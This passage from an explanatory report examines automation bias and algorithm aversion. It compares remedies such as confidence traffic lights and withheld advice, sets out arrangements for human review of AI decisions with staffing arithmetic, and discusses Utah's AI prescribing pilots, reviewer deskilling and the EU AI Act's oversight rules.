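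Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors who already had training in AI. Each doctor assessed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations.

One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which reminded doctors that it makes mistakes. The second was a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in then scored the doctor's reasoning. According to the trial's registered plan on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the score covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis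 and the next steps.

Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the cues probably helped, but the benefit could range from slight to very large.

The plan explains how the traffic light works. Three AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the light depends on the average:

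- **Red** means that the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests.
- **Orange** means that it is above that level but below 100%.
- **Green** means that all three models are 100% confident. A safety warning stays on the screen even then.

The 7.6-point benefit is an overall figure, so it doesn't show whether doctors rejected more bad recommendations, accepted more good ones or did both. However, half the recommendations were good, so the overall score would have been lower if the cues had led doctors to reject many of those. If the whole benefit came from the three bad recommendations, it would be about 15 points on those cases. The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues, but only the traffic light could have shown doctors which recommendations to doubt, because ChatGPT's general accuracy was the same for all six.

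### When the models share an error

The traffic light works only if at least one model detects errors that the others miss. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that each model gives full marks to a fifth of the wrong ones. If the models err independently, all three will give full marks to fewer than one wrong recommendation on average (50 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4). If they all make the same errors, perhaps because they were trained on the same outdated guideline, they will all give full marks to the same ten. The doctor would then see a green light on ten wrong recommendations, and might check them less carefully than without the light.

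The three raters are unlikely to be completely independent, since one of them is the model that wrote the recommendations. The trial may also have made the models look better at finding errors than they are. The researchers planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes that it might never have made. It may be much more confident in its own mistakes.

Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 75%, and two models are 100% confident while the third is 30% confident, the average is 77% and the light is orange. The third model may have been the only one to detect a dangerous drug interaction. Showing the lowest rating as well would solve this problem but cause more false alarms.

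False alarms would be more common in a hospital than in the trial. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In the trial, where half the recommendations were wrong, about 89% of red lights would be correct. If only 5% of recommendations were wrong, about 30% of red lights would be correct. Doctors might still find that useful, but they could also start ignoring red lights, as many have done with drug warnings.

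People may also give too much weight to agreement between an AI's assessments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with an AI that combined one assessment from photographs with another from the car's specifications. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, but participants who could see both followed its advice more often when the assessments agreed. Visible disagreement did not change what people did. Since neither agreement nor disagreement indicated whether the AI was right in this experiment, participants should have ignored both.

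Doctors may well treat a green light the same way. Before introducing one, a hospital should test the models on old cases in which the correct diagnosis is known and measure how often they give an error a green light.

### Deciding first

Designers can make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's, so that they don't anchor on it. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which this reduced over-reliance and could improve results even when people also had explanations.

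The drawback of deciding before checking the program's answer is the extra work. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes to judge a claim alone and one minute to check the program's answer. For 1,000 claims, only checking the answers takes about 17 hours, but deciding first and then checking takes 100 hours. An employer that bought the program to save time would probably accept the extra work only for the claims where a mistake would do the most harm.

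In most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people made their own decision before seeing the machine's answer. People who see the answer straight away at work may therefore over-rely on it more than those studies suggest.

Deciding first might also make people stick to their own answers. The trial of 72 doctors and most of the others described here can't show how often this happens, because they didn't compare people who decided first with people who didn't. However, an experiment on withheld advice shows that under-reliance can be high among people who have decided first.

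### Withholding advice

A system can withhold its answer when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the insurance program gives no answer on the 150 claims where its confidence is lowest, and these include 60 of its 100 errors. Its answers on the other 850 claims would be right 95% of the time instead of 90%. The reviewer could not over-rely on the missing answers, but would have to judge those 150 claims without help.

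When an AI sometimes withholds advice, people may also treat the advice it does give differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Each question had two good answers, and the rest were clearly worse. Participants always answered before seeing the AI's advice. About half of them received advice on every question, while the others received none on two of the middle four. The researchers compared how often people switched to the AI's answer on the last two questions, when everyone received advice.

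The 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly followed the AI's advice in 38.2% of decisions when it had always given advice, compared with 53.3% when it had sometimes been silent. Among everyone else, the figure fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to the silences, so their response seems to have depended on how expert they felt.

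Withholding some advice mainly kept acceptance from declining. When self-rated experts started with a poor answer, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Among those who had some advice withheld, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%.

Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice wears experts out. Experts reported less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent, but the researchers link only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance to the reduced effort, so most of the increase is still unexplained.

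The result is encouraging for reducing under-reliance, but the AI's advice was always good, so the experiment can't show the effect on over-reliance. Experts who became more receptive might also have accepted more bad advice. Some of the switches were from one good answer to the other, which didn't change the quality of the decision. The researchers chose at random which questions got no advice, whereas a real system would withhold its weakest advice and so might do better.

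### Getting people to use a good algorithm

Other remedies aim only to overcome algorithm aversion. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 results from 32 experiments on such remedies. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations, so about 59% of people who received a remedy were more favourable to the algorithm than the average person who did not.

The researchers divided the remedies into those that changed the person, the algorithm or the context in which people used it. Changes to the context worked best, with an effect size of 0.55, which means about 71% of people who received them scored above the untreated average. The two context changes the researchers suggested testing further were telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

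Context probably matters because aversion is often a reaction to the situation rather than to the algorithm's quality. The earlier meta-analysis found that people resist AI when a task seems to need personal treatment. A manager may resist a program described as "judging applicants" but accept the same program if it is described as "estimating how long a new employee will stay". However, different experiments tested different remedies, so the gap between 0.55 and 0.23 may partly reflect other differences between the experiments.

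These remedies count as successful if they make people less averse to the algorithm, even if people still can't tell its good advice from its bad. Knowing that a thousand users are satisfied, for example, doesn't show whether a particular recommendation is right. The remedies therefore suit algorithms that clearly outperform the people using them. Letting people make small changes to an algorithm's forecasts also increases use, and keeping those changes small limits the harm people can do by overriding it.

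### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Error it reduces | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explaining the output** | Under-reliance, but it can raise over-reliance | Reading time | Good evidence that it often fails to improve decisions |
| **Explanations that make checking easier** | Over-reliance | Finding facts that people can check | Promising, but limited |
| **Traffic light for each case** | Probably over-reliance | Running several models, and false reassurance if they share an error | One trial with 72 doctors and planted errors |
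| **General warning** | Over-reliance, sometimes | Almost nothing, but people may reject good advice on harder tasks | Mixed results from three experiments on one easy task |
| **Showing specific limitations** | Unclear, as the experiment measured ratings rather than acceptance | Testing the system to find its limitations | One experiment with 418 people |
| **Training** | Over-reliance, in part | Staff time | Weak |
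| **Deciding first** | Over-reliance | Judging every case without help, then checking the advice | Some experimental support, with less known about under-reliance |
| **Withholding advice** | Under-reliance among people who feel expert | People handle some cases alone | One experiment in which all the advice was good |
| **Changing the context** | Under-reliance | Little, but it may raise over-reliance | 32 experiments across all types of remedy, which measured aversion rather than discernment |

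## How should an organisation arrange human supervision of AI?

An organisation should give people the cases they judge better than the system does, let the system decide the rest, and check a sample of the system's decisions. Having a person approve every case takes the most staff and can make decisions worse. Whatever arrangement it uses, the organisation needs to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

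### Does adding a person help?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone.

People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and an AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. In another, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and an AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

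These experiments all appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they are weak evidence about today's far stronger AI. Later results are mixed. In the trial described earlier, doctors with access to GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-4 alone. Cardiologists who supervised AMIE did better than cardiologists who worked without it, but this doesn't show that they did better than AMIE would have alone.

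The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a clearer gain from an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because people and AI made different errors. The researchers pooled diagnoses that people and AI had made separately, so nobody had to decide whether to trust an AI diagnosis.

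An organisation can use its own past cases to compare how well people, the system, and the two together perform. If the system does best alone, having a person review every case will probably add expense and reduce accuracy. The organisation may still want a reviewer where an error would be disastrous, or so that customers have someone to appeal to.

### Four ways to use reviewers

| Arrangement | When it suits | Main weakness |
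|---|---|---|
| **A person approves every case** | There are few cases, errors are serious, and the reviewer has evidence that the system lacks | People start approving out of habit |
| **The system sorts cases between itself and people** | The system is less confident when it is wrong | Nobody sees its confident errors |
| **A person reviews a sample** | There are many cases, and people can put errors right later | Most errors take effect without anyone looking |
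| **A person steps in when an alarm sounds** | Decisions come too fast to check individually, but there is time to act after an alarm | False alarms, silent failures and slow reactions |

Agarwal and colleagues recommended sorting radiology cases between AI and radiologists. But the European Data Protection Supervisor's guide *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that systems often can't detect their own limits. Simple rules can help. For example, a benefits office could send every case in which two income records conflict to a person, whatever the program's confidence score.

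Random samples can miss errors that are concentrated in a small group. If 1% of claims are written in a minority language, a random sample of 300 will include about three of them. The EDPS therefore recommends samples that cover different groups, with more checks on cases that are risky or where the system's confidence is low.

Responding to alarms takes the most attention, because someone who has had nothing to do for hours must suddenly understand an emergency. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, who was supposed to supervise it, was watching a television show. Alarms work better when the system can pause safely while a person catches up, for example by holding a suspicious payment.

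### A staffing example

Suppose that an insurer's program decides 10,000 claims a week and gets 300 wrong. Each reviewer has 30 hours a week for reviews.

| Arrangement | Weekly work | Reviewers needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve every claim** | 10,000 checks of 6 minutes | 34 | 53 more right decisions |
| **Sort claims** | 1,000 full assessments of 12 minutes | 7 | 80 more right decisions |
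| **Review a sample** | 300 full assessments of 12 minutes | 2 | An estimate of the error rate |
| **Respond to alarms** | One person on duty for 60 hours | 2 | Depends on the alarm |

The first result assumes that reviewers catch half of the 300 errors but also override 1% of the 9,700 correct decisions. They fix 150 wrong decisions and make 97 correct ones wrong.

For the second arrangement, suppose the 1,000 claims the program is least confident about include 180 of its errors. The program would get the other 820 right. Reviewers who assess all 1,000 without seeing its answers get 900 right, a gain of 80. Sorting therefore produces a larger gain than universal approval, with about a fifth of the staff.

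Better reviewers could reverse that result. If they caught 80% of errors and overrode only 0.5% of right answers, approving every claim would produce about 191 more right decisions, 111 more than sorting would. But it would take 800 more hours than sorting, or about seven hours for each of those 111 decisions. That might be worthwhile for large claims, such as those for a burnt-down house, but probably not for small ones, such as those for lost suitcases.

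Reviewing the sample corrects few errors, but it shows whether the program is getting worse. If reviewers find nine errors in one week's sample of 300 claims, the true error rate is probably between 1.4% and 5.6%. Combining four weeks with the same result would narrow the range to about 2.1% to 4.1%.

This insurer would do well to sort its claims and also sample the 9,000 that the program decides alone, which would take nine reviewers. Without the sample, a new kind of forgery that the program accepts with high confidence could go unnoticed for months.

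### Utah's prescribing pilot

An organisation can also start with close supervision and loosen it as evidence builds up. In October 2026, Utah approved an AI from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

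The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts for 12 months from launch. It gives the company relief from some rules but expressly does not endorse the technology.

Utah had already let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions. Doctors verify the first 250 renewals of each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board sent the state a letter of concern (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The board argued that it was best placed to judge whether the renewals met the standard of care, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The state's AI office found that the system was operating safely and declined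 to suspend it.

The number of patients is weak evidence on its own for loosening supervision. If doctors find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 without an error, they can be equally confident that it is below 0.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 prescriptions without an error.

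Those limits also hold only if doctors notice every error. If they notice only half, the limits double to about 6% and 1.2%. A doctor who approves prescriptions without reading them would record no errors, however many the AI made.

A state should want evidence that its doctors catch errors, for example from test cases with known mistakes, before it takes the first step of letting them review the AI's decisions afterwards instead of approving them beforehand. It should also want results from varied patients and enough time for side effects to appear. A hundred patients could sign up within days, but a bad skin reaction might take weeks to develop.

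The second step needs stronger evidence. A doctor who reviews every decision afterwards can still phone a patient and stop the treatment, but if the doctor checks only a sample, most patients lose that protection. Suppose the AI writes 400 prescriptions a week, of which four are wrong on average, and a doctor checks 20. The sample has an 18% chance of including an error each week. On average, the AI would have issued about 22 wrong prescriptions by the end of the week in which the doctor first saw one.

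The organisation should also be able to restore full human approval, for example after a serious error, a new version of the AI or a change in its patients, until the system has built up a new record. This will matter more as the programme grows. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that three new pilots could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review.

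### What does a reviewer need?

Reviewers can be formally allowed to override a system but unable to do so in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category. But the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to change it, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

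A reviewer needs at least the following:

- **Time.** If a reviewer has six minutes for each claim and needs eight to examine the photographs, the employer has in effect decided that nobody will examine them.
- **Information.** Reviewers should see the evidence behind an output, and ideally evidence that the system did not use. Otherwise they can only guess whether it is right.
- **Authority.** They need to be able to change a decision, and to stop the system if it is making the same mistake repeatedly.
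- **Protection.** An override that was reasonable at the time should not count against a reviewer because the system later proved right. If managers demand a written reason for every override but never for an acceptance, reviewers will learn to accept.
- **Feedback.** Reviewers should find out how their decisions turned out, including the outputs they accepted.

Performance targets can make human supervision ineffective. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a program compared people's tax and welfare records and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because management rewarded volume.

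Reviewers may also share their employer's priorities. The EDPS describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system. Participants were no more inclined to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. An employer that wants fair decisions should therefore test the system for discrimination rather than leave the problem to its reviewers.

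A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes, and the same is true of a second AI model. In Skitka's study, pairs of students followed as many wrong directives from an automated system as students working alone. The two reviewers should at least reach their answers separately.

### Planted errors and records of overrides

An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting errors for them to find. Airports do this with software called Threat Image Projection, which adds fictitious weapons and other threats to X-ray images of bags at unpredictable times. Screeners find out immediately whether they caught or missed the threat, so the test also serves as practice.

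An insurer could test its reviewers by adding old claims that its program got wrong to their work, then removing them before paying any claims. Real errors make a better test than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. The insurer should also add some correct decisions that look suspicious, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. It should plant few errors, since people check more carefully when errors are common.

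Planted errors are better for judging a supervision arrangement than for ranking individual reviewers. If one reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If seven reviewers together catch 84 of 140, the plausible range for the group's catch rate is roughly 52% to 68%.

Records of real decisions can also help an organisation assess its supervision, but an acceptance rate alone is not enough to judge it. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure doesn't show whether the 5% they didn't follow were the wrong ones.

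A useful record includes the system's output, the final decision, the reason for any override, the time the reviewer spent and what happened afterwards. The organisation can then check whether overrides are right more often than the outputs they replaced, and whether this depends on the reason given. If reviewers give the same reason for dozens of overrides, the organisation should probably fix the system. Review times can also reveal careless checking, since someone who approves 50 claims in five minutes can't have opened the photographs submitted with them.

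### Do reviewers lose their skills?

Reviewers can catch errors only while they still understand the work, and using AI may erode that understanding. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), which studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

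In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI. The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

It is less clear that the doctors had lost skill. The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have lowered the detection rate. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than without it in the first period. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, as other trials suggest, something besides lost skill probably helped lower the detection rate.

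Three months also seems a short time for these doctors to lose a skill, since each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They may have got used to the AI pointing things out and looked less carefully without it. That habit would still harm patients whenever the AI was unavailable, but it might wear off quickly. To find out whether doctors lose skill or just pick up this habit, a trial could randomly assign them to work with or without AI for several months, then test them all without it, once immediately and again a few weeks later.

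The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that people who review AI's work lose the practice they need to review it well. It recommends that they regularly work without AI, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. The article offers no evidence that this works in offices or hospitals, and patients would lose any benefit of the AI whenever staff worked without it. Staff could instead practise on old cases, and their scores would show the organisation whether their unaided judgment was getting worse.

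Sorting cases by difficulty may also make the job harder for new staff to learn, because if the system handles every easy case, they have to start with the harder ones.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and law enforcement. *Article 14*, which the European Commission has published online, requires the company that provides such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

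These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring and lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

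Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing of their data. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the law authorises them with safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions, even if it has a token human reviewer. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender's choice depends decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

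They also criticise the AI Act for relying on people to be aware of a bias that design and working conditions help to cause. The Act expressly makes the provider responsible for enabling this awareness, but the organisation using the system sets the workload and targets. A provider might simply add a notice that people tend to over-rely on AI. The trials of general warnings described earlier had mixed results, and a notice would not reduce the workload of a reviewer with a thousand claims a day.

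The awareness rule is also hard to enforce. A single wrong decision can't prove automation bias, and in many cases, such as choosing whom to interview, people disagree about what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. They also warn that providers might encourage reviewers to reject too many of the system's outputs, because the law names automation bias but not algorithm aversion.

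There is still a good case for the rules. Awareness is only one of Article 14's requirements, and the power to override or stop a system is useful even to someone with no training in psychology. Article 26 requires organisations using a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Laux and Ruschemeier read these provisions together as requiring effective oversight, so a mere notice would not be enough.

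The law can also protect people whom the market does not. The insurer described earlier had no financial reason to look for valid claims that its program had rejected, but a legal duty can give it one.

The technical standards matter a great deal because a system that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026, only one standard, on how AI providers manage quality, had been published, and the rest were still in development. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They also mention testing each oversight arrangement as an ideal that is possible but costly. Planting errors would be a fairly cheap way to run such tests, and would let regulators see what share of a system's errors its overseers catch.
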